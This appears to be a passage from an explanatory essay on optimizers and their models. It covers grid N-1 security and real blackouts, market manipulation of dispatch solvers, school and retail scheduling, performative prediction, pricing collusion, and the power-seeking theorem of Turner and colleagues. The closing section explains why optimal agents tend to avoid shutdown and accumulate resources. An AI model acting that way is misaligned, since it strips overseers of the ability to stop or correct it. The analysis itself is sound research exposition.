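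With two lines, if one fails, all its flow shifts to the other, so the factor is 1. If the emergency limit is also 100 MW, the two lines together can carry only 100 MW. The remote station then supplies 100 MW and the local one 80 MW, for $6,000 an hour.

Security costs $2,400 an hour in this case. Suppose a blackout would last two hours and cost the city $10,000 per MWh of lost supply, or $3.6 million in total. Security would then be worth its cost if a line failed more than about once every two months. The N-1 criterion applies even if the lines are more reliable than that, because it does not depend on the cost or probability of a blackout.

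A line takes time to overheat, so operators often allow a higher flow, up to an emergency rating, for a limited period after a failure. If this rating is 120 MW, the remote station can supply 120 MW and the local one 60 MW, and the cost falls to $5,400 an hour.

Both plans provide preventive security, because every flow stays within its emergency limit even before anyone reacts to the outage. Corrective security allows a larger overload if a planned action will remove it in time. For example, if a line can carry 150 MW for five minutes and the local station can raise its output by 30 MW in that time, the plan can take 150 MW from the remote station.

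| Security rule | Remote station | Local station | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 MW | 0 MW | $3,600 |
| Preventive, 100 MW limit | 100 MW | 80 MW | $6,000 |
| Preventive, 120 MW emergency rating | 120 MW | 60 MW | $5,400 |
| Corrective, 150 MW for five minutes | 150 MW | 30 MW | $4,500 |

The corrective plan is cheaper, but it also requires the local station to respond within five minutes and to hold that output in reserve. Operators need reserves for the loss of power stations too. If the largest generating unit on a grid produces 1,000 MW, other units must be able to replace that output quickly, and the lines must have room to deliver it.

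In every secure plan in the table, losing one line would bring the other exactly to its limit. The solver optimizes as hard as before, and the lines have slack on an ordinary day only because the rule requires it. A third identical line would lower the cost of this slack. If one of the three failed, each remaining line would pick up half of its flow, so the three could safely carry 200 MW, and the city could again buy all its power from the remote station.

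For a grid with 1,000 lines, the N-1 criterion produces 999,000 constraints, one for each surviving line after each possible single-line outage. Solvers can handle this many, often by leaving most of them out, checking which ones the resulting plan violates, adding those and solving again. Planning for every pair of simultaneous outages would take about 500 million constraints, and there are more than eight trillion ways to lose five lines at once. Operators therefore plan for only selected combinations of outages, if any.

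### A model without voltage

Alternating current makes these flows awkward to calculate. If resistance is negligible, the power flowing from point $i$ to point $j$ is

$$f_{ij} = \frac{V_i V_j}{x_{ij}} \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j) \approx \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

Here $V$ is the voltage relative to its normal value, $x$ measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current, and $\theta$ is the timing of the voltage wave, expressed as an angle. The approximation on the right sets every voltage to its normal value and treats the sine of a small angle as equal to the angle. It overstates the flow by about 0.5% when the angles differ by 10 degrees and by about 5% when they differ by 30. Because it is linear, a solver can handle thousands of lines and outages quickly. *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* (Ren, Dobson and Carreras, 2008) describes it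 as a good first approximation.

The approximation leaves out voltage and reactive power. Reactive power moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering net energy, but it controls voltage. If a region has more reactive power than its equipment absorbs, the voltage rises.

Operators compensate for this by checking the plan afterwards with the full equations, for the intact grid and the outages on their list. If a voltage is out of range, they can lower the limit on a line or require a certain station to run, and solve the dispatch problem again. So the proof of optimality applies to a model without voltages, and a separate calculation is needed to show that the voltages are safe. This calculation usually gives the state of the grid after it has settled, not what happens in the seconds before.

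### Who sets the rule

An EU regulation of 2017 makes the N-1 criterion binding on European grid operators. Each operator lists possible failures and checks its plans against them. Regional centres check neighbouring grids together, and national regulators oversee compliance. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the standards. The federal energy regulator approves them and can fine a company more than $1 million a day for a violation.

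An operator can't waive the N-1 rule to save money, which is the most important kind of independence for a rule that constrains a cost-minimizing solver. But the operator still supplies the grid model and much of the contingency list.

### Ohio in 2003

American grid companies were following the reliability standards voluntarily when a blackout on 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later, Congress passed a law to make the standards mandatory.

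According to the joint US–Canadian investigation, just after 3 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the grid in northern Ohio could still have survived any one of more than 800 listed failures. Then a high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected, although it was carrying less than half its rated load. The limit used for that line in the model was valid only if nothing was growing too close to it.

The grid survived this loss, as the criterion requires. Under the rules at the time, operators then had 30 minutes to adjust the system so that it could survive another failure. FirstEnergy, the local utility, did not do this because its alarm software had stopped working almost an hour earlier and its operators had not noticed. MISO, which was responsible for monitoring the wider region, was also having trouble with the program that estimates the state of the grid from measurements.

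Two more lines touched trees within 40 minutes. The remaining lines became overloaded, and shortly after 4 p.m. outages began to spread across the north-east. This was a cascading failure, in which each loss puts more strain on other components and causes the next. A correct N-1 calculation would have warned the operators, but they did not know which lines were still in service, so they could not make one.

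### Texas in 2021

Planning for one failure at a time works best when failures are independent. Suppose two lines are each out of service 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both will be out at the same time for less than an hour a year. But if half of each line's outages happen during storms, which take up 1% of the year, then each line is out half the time during a storm. Both are out together for a quarter of that storm time, or about 22 hours a year.

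Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) analyzed outage records in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* and found that bad weather significantly raises the rate of line outages and also interacts with cascading.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, sized its emergency reserves to cover the loss of its two largest generating units, roughly 2,800 MW. In February 2021, extreme cold froze equipment at power stations and gas wells across the state. At the worst point, more than 50,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable. ERCOT ordered power cuts of up to 20,000 MW to save the rest of the grid. More than 4.5 million homes lost power, some for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

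No dispatch program could have met demand with the stations still available. Meeting it would have required earlier weatherproofing and a reliable gas supply, neither of which is a variable in economic dispatch.

### Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025

On the morning of the Iberian blackout, the calculations showed a secure grid, but more than 50 million people lost power shortly after noon. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), people from two unaffected grid operators led the panel, which also included regulators and staff of the affected companies.

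The Spanish electricity market selects power stations mainly by price. Red Eléctrica, which runs the transmission grid, then adds any others the grid needs for technical reasons. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) explains that the company calculates the minimum conventional generation needed to control voltage in each hour. For 28 April, it scheduled three nuclear and seven gas-fired units for this purpose, according to Strategic Energy.

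One of the ten units, in Andalusia, broke down the evening before. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but concluded after morning security assessments that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other recorded day in 2025. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, and they have an interest in the dispute over whether the grid operator or the power stations were to blame.

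Just after noon, power began to swing back and forth between parts of the European grid. Spanish and French operators stopped the swings by cutting exports to France, reconnecting lines and fixing the flow on a direct-current link between the two countries. These measures also raised the voltage in Spain, because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power. Red Eléctrica decided to start another gas-fired station in the south, which would have been ready at 14:00.

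At 12:32 the voltage began to climb quickly. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and the earlier factual findings give this sequence:

| Time | Event | Estimated generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar units cut output or disconnect | 525 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
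| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current links to France and Morocco are all open | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses | |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power. Losing it raised the voltage further, which caused other plants to disconnect.

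Automatic defences made little difference because engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation. As the frequency fell, the defences cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand, which also raises the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the defences worked as designed, and restoring power took up to 16 hours in some parts of Spain.

### Why nothing held the voltage down

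Most renewable plants in Spain kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, as the rules required. A solar plant that absorbs 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 Mvar at 50 MW. In the minute after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. At the same ratio, this would have removed about 100 Mvar of absorption just when the grid needed more.

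Some of these plants were probably responding to prices. According to EPRI, renewable plants across the country cut output that morning when the price turned negative and raised it again when the price recovered. This response was sensible for each plant, but it didn't take the effect on voltage into account.

Conventional stations were supposed to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, but several absorbed less than they should have. The rules required them to meet their target only 75% of the time and imposed no financial penalty if they fell short. Red Eléctrica also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand and had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

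The margin for error was also very small. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grid below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages. The Granada transformer's protection switched it off when the voltage on the grid side was about 418 kV, probably because the voltage on the plant's side was higher.

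Some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of the European grid even with much more inertia. But according to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

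### Was the grid N-1 secure?

Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that the regional coordination centre's analysis had found no violations of the N-1 criterion. Digital Substation, summarizing the final report, writes that the grid was N-1 secure through the morning of the blackout, according to all the operators' coordination calculations.

In a statement on its findings, Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion", and in its full report it counted the failures up to "N-12". But that count includes the power swings, the stations that failed to absorb reactive power, and many disconnections that followed from earlier ones. Any cascade has many failures if each is counted separately, and the N-1 criterion is meant to stop the first from causing the others. The Granada transformer was carrying 355 MW, about a third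 of the output of a large nuclear unit, and losing it should not have been enough to bring down an N-1 secure grid.

Red Eléctrica stated that its daily calculations always assume every plant complies with the rules, which is the best explanation for the discrepancy. Under this assumption, conventional stations absorb the reactive power they are supposed to, and solar plants stay connected until the voltage reaches the legal threshold. The calculations could be correct under this assumption and still overstate the safety of the real grid.

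A grid operator can't easily inspect every relay in the country, so some of the blame may lie with the plants' owners. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing after the final report. But EPRI points out that high voltages had repeatedly disconnected generators and customers in earlier years, and that the problem was especially noticeable in the weeks before the blackout. This history should have cast doubt on the assumption that plants would behave as the rules required.

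The checks also failed to account for how quickly a cascade can develop. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) proposes a test that simulates how voltages change over time and when each plant's protection would respond, to detect a coming cascade while ordinary voltage checks still show no problem. The official scale for grid incidents counts a high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, but the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds before it collapsed, according to a chapter of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

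None of this shows that a solver caused the blackout. Red Eléctrica did aim for the minimum voltage-controlling generation, which leaves little margin if the model is too optimistic, and EPRI lists "market-driven dispatch patterns" as a contributing factor. But a more expensive schedule would have helped only if it had included more plants that actually controlled the voltage.

### Does N-1 reduce blackouts in the long run?

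Forcing a plan to survive an outage clearly makes it safer on the day. The long-run effect is less certain, because demand grows and companies find uses for spare capacity. Suppose both lines to the city are upgraded from 100 MW to 120 MW. At first, losing one line would leave the other with 20 MW to spare. The solver then schedules another 20 MW from the remote station, so losing one line would again leave the other at its limit. The city pays less for its power, but the supply is no more reliable than before.

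Ren and colleagues simulated this process on a standard test grid with 118 connection points, based on part of an old American network. In each round, demand grows slightly and some lines fail at random. A linear program adjusts the power stations to avoid cutting off customers, and overloaded lines may also fail. The grid's owners then upgrade lines according to a fixed policy. Each simulation ran for 50,000 rounds, and Ren and colleagues used only the last 30,000, after the statistics had settled.

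Under one policy, the owners upgraded any line that would overload after one of the ten most severe single outages. Customers still lost power in 11.4% of the rounds. If the cost of a blackout is proportional to the power lost, the larger blackouts contributed more than twice as much risk as the smaller ones.

The alternative was to upgrade lines only after they had failed in a blackout. This led to more small blackouts, but the distribution of blackout sizes was otherwise almost the same. The N-1 grid needed about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt it delivered. Cutting the list of outages planned for from ten to one caused many more small blackouts, while extending it from ten to fifty hardly changed the distribution of sizes.

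In this model, the N-1 criterion mostly prevents small blackouts. This is surprising for such an expensive rule, but the result comes from one small test grid, and Ren and colleagues did not compare the rule with having no reliability policy. They also left out voltage, software faults and human error, which were important in the 2003 and 2025 blackouts. The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that spare capacity created by an upgrade may not last if the optimizer is free to use it.

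Some engineers would prefer a risk-based rule that weighs each combination of failures by its probability and cost. Planners could then treat two lines on a stormy ridge differently from two in a sheltered valley. Ren and colleagues mention an early comparison in which such a method made medium-sized blackouts slightly less likely than N-1 did. But Dai, Noebels and colleagues warn in *Risk Assessment and Mitigation of Cascading Failures* (2023) that reliable cost estimates are difficult to obtain.

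A solver that minimized expected cost would also exploit errors in the outage probabilities, leaving the grid exposed to outages whose likelihood planners had underestimated. The N-1 criterion wastes some money guarding against unlikely failures, but avoids this problem because it does not use probabilities.

### Why operators can accept the cheapest plan

N-1 dispatch is a kind of robust optimization in which the plan has to work for every failure on a list. The solver can go all the way to the optimum because people have decided beforehand which failures the plan must survive, and the solver can't ignore any of them to save money. The planners don't need to know why a component might fail. Whether lightning, a lorry or a software fault disconnects a line, the plan should work, provided that only that line fails and the rest of the grid behaves as the model predicts.

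The N-1 criterion protects against ordinary operational failure. It was not designed to restrain a program that acts against human control, and none of the three blackouts involved such a program. In Spain, operators switched equipment by hand more than a hundred times on the morning of the blackout in ways that affected voltage, and no program resisted them.

The N-1 criterion protects the grid only to the extent that the contingency list is complete and the grid model is accurate, and both tend to improve after a failure. The ENTSO-E panel wants generators to respond to voltage, reactors to switch automatically, and grid operators to check the plants' protection settings. Enlit World reports that the panel also wants operators to plan for rapid voltage changes and keep enough reactive power in reserve to handle them. These measures would bring the model closer to the real grid and restore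 some of the missing margin.

Other countries need them too. Power Magazine reports that the panel saw similar root causes in a 2024 grid failure in south-east Europe and began by amending two recommendations from that investigation. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that another ENTSO-E investigation had found that overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

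## When people respond to the optimizer

Human coupling is the degree to which people respond to an optimizer's plans or are themselves among the things it schedules. It can take three forms: people may exploit the optimizer, it may schedule their time, or their reactions may change the data behind its next plan. These responses are harder to list than the ways a transmission line might fail, because people react to what the optimizer does or to what they expect it to do. Engineers can list the line's failures without considering who would profit from them.

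### Bids that exploit a correct solver

The programs that schedule power stations rely on prices that the stations' owners submit. An owner names one price for running at the lowest stable output and another for each megawatt-hour (MWh) above it. The grid operator normally pays everyone the market price. If that does not cover what an owner asked for, the operator adds a make-whole payment, so that the owner does not lose money by following its instructions.

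Suppose a grid needs 250 MW for an hour, and other stations would supply it at $32 per MWh, or $8,000 in total. An old gas plant can't run below 100 MW. Its owner asks $90 per MWh for the first 100 MW, twice its production cost, and offers to pay the grid $30 per MWh to take another 150 MW. The bid totals $9,000 − $4,500 = $4,500. The solver accepts it and can prove that no other combination of bids is cheaper.

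On the day itself, the owner submits new prices slightly above the market, so the operator turns the plant down to 100 MW and buys the other 150 MW elsewhere. The plant never produces the power that made its bid look cheap. An ordinary make-whole payment would bring the owner's income up to $9,000. But under the California formula of 2010, turning the plant down meant the owner received the full $9,000 on top of $3,200 in market revenue. The owner profits by $7,700, and customers pay $17,000 for $8,000 worth of power.

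The prices in this example follow FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), a settlement between the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and JPMorgan's power-trading company. JPMorgan controlled several inefficient gas plants in Southern California that usually cost more to run than their power would sell for. Two of them had rarely run and were losing money until September 2010, when the company began bidding in this way. By the following March, they had earned $21.9 million at market prices and collected $34.6 million in make-whole payments, while spending $29.5 million on fuel and operations. An internal spreadsheet projected profits of $1.5–2 billion by 2018 if the method worked for all the company's Californian plants.

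The regulator's staff investigated 12 such strategies in California and the Midwest. One exploited a constraint that was accurate. A power station cannot stop instantly, so the scheduling program has to let it slow down gradually. JPMorgan offered to pay the grid to take its power late in the evening, and the program scheduled the plants to run until midnight. In its bids for the next day, which the program did not yet have, JPMorgan asked for $999 per MWh for the two hours after midnight. The program had to buy power at that price while the plants slowed down, although the market price was about $12.

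People stopped some of this bidding. A manual override at MISO, the Midwestern operator, blocked a bid that would have earned about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas. Market monitors reported the bidding, and the operators made emergency changes to their rules. But JPMorgan began 10 of the 12 strategies during the investigation. It agreed to pay $410 million, of which $124 million went back to Californian customers, according to California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). The company admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

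In the paint plant, the model gap was accidental, and the solver happened to exploit it. JPMorgan's traders looked for gaps and wrote bids to exploit them, so an error rate measured before anyone had a reason to look for gaps is a poor guide to the error rate afterwards. Mild optimization, which picks at random among the best-looking schedules, would not have helped much, because the example bid looks $3,500 cheaper than the alternative and would often be in the schedule picked. Randomness would at least have made the outcome harder to predict, and FERC found that JPMorgan could usually predict the programs' decisions after some testing.

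The regulator relies on a general ban on manipulation because, as it wrote in 2006, "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". Unlike a list of constraints, the ban covers tricks nobody has thought of yet, but the regulator usually enforces it only after someone has collected the money.

### School start times in Boston

Families in Boston were not trying to exploit anything. They objected to what an optimized schedule would do to their day.

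A school bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times. If three schools each need ten buses and all start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they start an hour apart, ten may be enough. Starting some schools later so teenagers can sleep more therefore tends to push other schools earlier, unless the district pays for more buses.

In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) first optimized the routes. Their program generated several possible sets of routes for each school, then chose one set per school so that buses could go on from one school to the next. Its plan needed 530 buses, compared with 650 when staff planned by hand. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in the first year and saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

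The program for start times was less exact. It repeatedly picked a few schools at random and found the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, so it could not prove that the final schedule was the best. In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved a reform based on this work. It gave new times to 105 of the city's 125 schools, WBUR (2017) reported, and some younger children would have started at 7:15. Some elementary schools would have moved about two hours earlier, according to CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests*. Parents pointed out that they would have to pay for more after-school care. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) attributes the early starts to the district's wish to limit bus costs.

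Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December. In a letter that appears in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the schedule would have met its academic goals but disrupted families more than the district had intended.

The designers had considered survey data on which start times parents preferred, and found that even a slight improvement in satisfaction would require many more buses. But a preference for 8:00 over 7:15 does not show how hard it would be for a parent to rearrange a job and childcare that depend on the old time. The protests were also an imperfect measure of the public interest. Under the old times, elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, and poorer families had been less likely to answer the survey. Dropping the plan kept the inequality in start times and disappointed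 families who wanted high schools to start later.

Delarue and Martin, working with Zhen Lian, took a different approach in San Francisco. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, they looked for "good enough" schedules rather than the best ones. A simpler estimate of bus costs cut the computing time from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. Officials could tick their priorities in a spreadsheet and compare the results. The district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saves about $5.5 million a year. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the paper on the project, reports a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff the following year in which a majority of elementary school parents and staff approved.

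This resembles mild optimization, except that people who knew the schools chose among the good schedules instead of picking one at random, as quantilization would. The comparison with Boston is imperfect because a new state law required later starts and the pandemic had already disrupted everyone's routine.

### Stable shifts at Gap

A randomized trial at the clothing retailer Gap gives better evidence of what a scheduling model can leave out. Retail scheduling software typically forecasts a store's sales from the same week of the previous year, converts the forecast into hours of work, and divides those hours among the available staff. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, point out that this software treats workers as interchangeable and leaves out the problems unstable hours cause, such as staff who quit or don't know where the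 stock is.

The trial ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. All 28 published schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts. In 19 randomly chosen stores, managers also tried to keep shift times consistent and give each employee similar shifts every week. They promised a core group at least 20 hours a week, though not as a firm guarantee. Staff could swap shifts through an app, and some stores received extra staff at set times. The other nine stores were the control group.

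*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) found that the changes raised sales by 3.3% and reduced labour by 1.8%, so productivity rose by 5.1%. The 2018 report had given a 7% rise in median sales. Schedules became only slightly more stable. In the best quarter, the start or end time changed by at least 15 minutes for 38% of shifts in the treated stores, compared with 43% in the control stores.

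Requiring consistent shifts leaves fewer schedules to choose from. In a model that gives stability no value, the best schedule under the new rules can't score higher than the best one without them, and it will often score lower. The stores that adopted the rules did better anyway, which suggests that the model valued schedules incorrectly. But the trial can't show which of the changes helped. Managers had also been heavily editing the computer's schedules by hand, so the control stores were not following a solver's optimum. Customer traffic explained only 30% of the weekly variation in hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed deliveries, promotions and executive visits at short notice.

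### Predictions that change the outcome

An optimizer's plan can also alter the data that people will use to improve it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. Their framework needs two lines:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

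Here $\theta$ stands for the settings of the predictive model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results once people act on its predictions, and $\ell$ measures its error. The first line is the model's performative risk, the average error it will actually have. The second line is retraining, which finds the model that would be best if people went on behaving as they did under the previous one.

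Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the default rate is 6% plus 0.4 times the rate the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 6%, then 8.4% of borrowers default. If it retrains on that result and predicts 8.4%, about 9.4% default. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the outcome both settle at 10%, and further retraining changes nothing. They call such a model performatively stable.

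The model now matches the bank's data, yet four in every hundred borrowers default because of the prediction itself. If the bank had predicted no defaults, only 6% of borrowers would have defaulted, and the average squared error would have been 0.06 instead of 0.09. Optimizing harder at each step would not have helped, because each retraining already found the exact minimum for data that the previous prediction had shaped.

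Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the error measure is well behaved and people's responses are not too sensitive to the model, retraining converges to a stable model that is close to the best one. Without those conditions, a stable model may be far from the best. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest performative risk. Stability is also fairly easy to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that learning methods converge to stability if they have no regret, meaning that in the long run they do about as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight. So a company can't assume that its model is good just because the model has stopped changing.

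### How pricing programs keep prices high

When competing companies all use pricing programs, each program's data depend on what the others do. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing, and each sells $100 - 2p + q$ items a day, where $p$ is its own price in pounds and $q$ is its rival's. If each shop chooses the most profitable price given the other's, both charge £33.

Suppose neither shop's model includes the rival's price, and the two prices have always moved together. In the data, sales then look like $100 - p$, and the best price in that model is £50, which is also what the two shops would charge if they formed a cartel. Each program has found the exact optimum of its model, and each shop sells the 50 items that its model predicts. A shop could discover the mistake by changing its price while its rival's stayed the same. Cutting it to £37.50 would raise its daily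 profit from £2,500 to about £2,810.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) analyses this kind of error and tests its results with a model of demand for rental apartments in the United States. Programs can also reach high prices by learning. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) credits Calvano and colleagues' 2020 work with making this widely debated. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) explains that in such experiments, programs that know only their own past profits settle on prices above the competitive level. Some learn to respond to a price cut with their own, which makes undercutting no longer worthwhile. Researchers are also testing whether AI agents that run simulated businesses do the same.

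The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarizes a study by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. If the software had simply been better at forecasting demand, one station should have gained by adopting it alone, so the result suggests that margins rose because the programs interacted.

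Regulators could require sellers to use algorithms that behave competitively, but certifying each one separately would not guarantee competitive prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes several algorithms that provably reach the competitive outcome when all sellers use them. But work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025), cited in the paper on misspecified models, shows that prices can still exceed the competitive level if one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm and a rival optimizes against it.

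American courts are still working out how the law applies to pricing algorithms. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, and that a federal court has let several states continue their own case. Another federal court has blocked, on constitutional grounds, part of New York's law on rent-setting algorithms (PYMNTS, *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate*, 2026). In California, drivers have sued Walmart, BP and other petrol station operators over an AI pricing tool, though their claims remain allegations (PYMNTS, *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing*, 2026).

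None of these programs resisted its owner's control, and the owners may be pleased with the results. The harm falls on customers, whose losses the objective does not include. Still, a program that learns over many rounds how to influence a rival does more than a solver that returns one plan, because repeated runs can reward influence that a single run cannot.

### Allowing for anything a person might do

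Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which gives each person a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to check that the safety specification holds for every behaviour in the set. The dispatcher who assumed that every road might be congested did the same for traffic.

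The guarantee is strong because it does not depend on predicting anyone, but it has a drawback, and Dalrymple and colleagues do not estimate how large it is. The paint plant gives a rough idea. In a version of the example without the mixer wash, the person running the mixer may take longer over each batch than the model assumes. A plan then passes only if it fits into the day at every speed in the set.

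| Behaviour the plan must allow for | Plans that pass | Best guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the modelled speed | 30 | £3,100 |
| Up to 10% slower | 25 | £2,700 |
| Up to 25% slower | 22 | £2,500 |
| Up to 50% slower | 17 | £2,100 |
| Up to twice the time | 11 | £1,600 |
| Anything, including not coming in | 1 | £0 |

The only plan that passes the last test is to make no paint, so someone has to choose a narrower set. That choice is an assumption about people, and if knowing the plan gives people a reason to act outside the set, the assumption is hard to check.

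The method works better where rules limit what people can do. California's market had such rules in 2010. An owner could ask no more than twice the estimated cost of minimum output, and could not bid below −$30 per MWh. JPMorgan's first strategy stayed within both limits. Someone who checked the make-whole formula against every permitted sequence of bids could have found the flaw before any trader did, and fixed the formula without guessing what traders would want.

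A fixed set of behaviours is less useful for a problem like Gap's. Kesavan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to employees working harder when their schedules were better. If the verifier assumes the same worst behaviour under every schedule, it leaves out this extra effort. Letting the set depend on the schedule would fix this, but would require the kind of behavioural model that nondeterminism was supposed to avoid.

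In Boston, verifying the schedule against a wider set of behaviours would not have helped. Even if the district had proved that every bus would arrive on time however late the children reached their stops, parents would still have objected to a 7:15 start.

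## Why a solver that returns one plan does not seek power

Traders in California and parents in Boston upset optimized plans, but the programs in those cases never worked against the people who ran them. Some researchers expect that more capable optimizers would, even without a hostile goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a good enough optimizer might try to get them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was given the job of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and turned the whole planet into computers to help.

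Power-seeking means choosing actions because they keep options open or gain control that would serve many different goals. Sceptics say the worry that machines might seek power projects human instincts onto them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) tried to settle part of this disagreement with mathematics.

### One end state against three

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, the kind of model behind ACAS X, but leave the rewards unspecified and ask what the best behaviour usually looks like. Suppose an agent starts at a fork, where going left leads to end state A and going right leads to a junction from which it can move on to end state B, C or D. It stays in whichever end state it reaches and collects that state's reward at every step.

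Let each state's reward be an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution. A patient agent cares about its average reward in the long run, so anything it collects on the way hardly counts, and it heads for the best of the four end states. Each is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right:

$$P(\text{right is optimal}) = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

Going right is usually optimal because most of the agent's possible goals are there, not because the agent values options for their own sake. An agent that maximized only its next reward would compare A with the junction, and would go right just half the time.

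Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the average reward per step that an agent could obtain from there, across many possible goals:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total reward under the best behaviour from $s$ onwards, $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$ at the start, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The expectation is over the possible reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

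Turner and colleagues' theorem does not require rewards to be random. If any four different rewards are shuffled among the end states, the highest is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements. They mean this kind of count when they write that "most" reward functions favour a choice. In general, if the long-run outcomes on one branch include a relabelled copy of those on the other, at least as many shuffles favour the larger branch as the smaller one.

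The result applies to an optimal agent that can see which state it is in, in an environment with finitely many states and the right symmetry. The version about end states also requires that the agent maximize its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved this.

Designers often represent shutdown as a single end state, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player next to a ghost can go one way and lose, or the other way and reach thousands of further outcomes. Most reward functions favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

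Without the junction, the agent makes a single choice among $N$ end states. Each is optimal with probability $1/N$, and each has a power of 1/2. No choice keeps more options open than another, so the tendency to seek power disappears. If one of the states is "switched off", however, some other state will still be optimal most of the time. The same is true of every other state, but it shows that even a single choice can be harmful if some of its options are harmful.

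### A complete plan can have many steps

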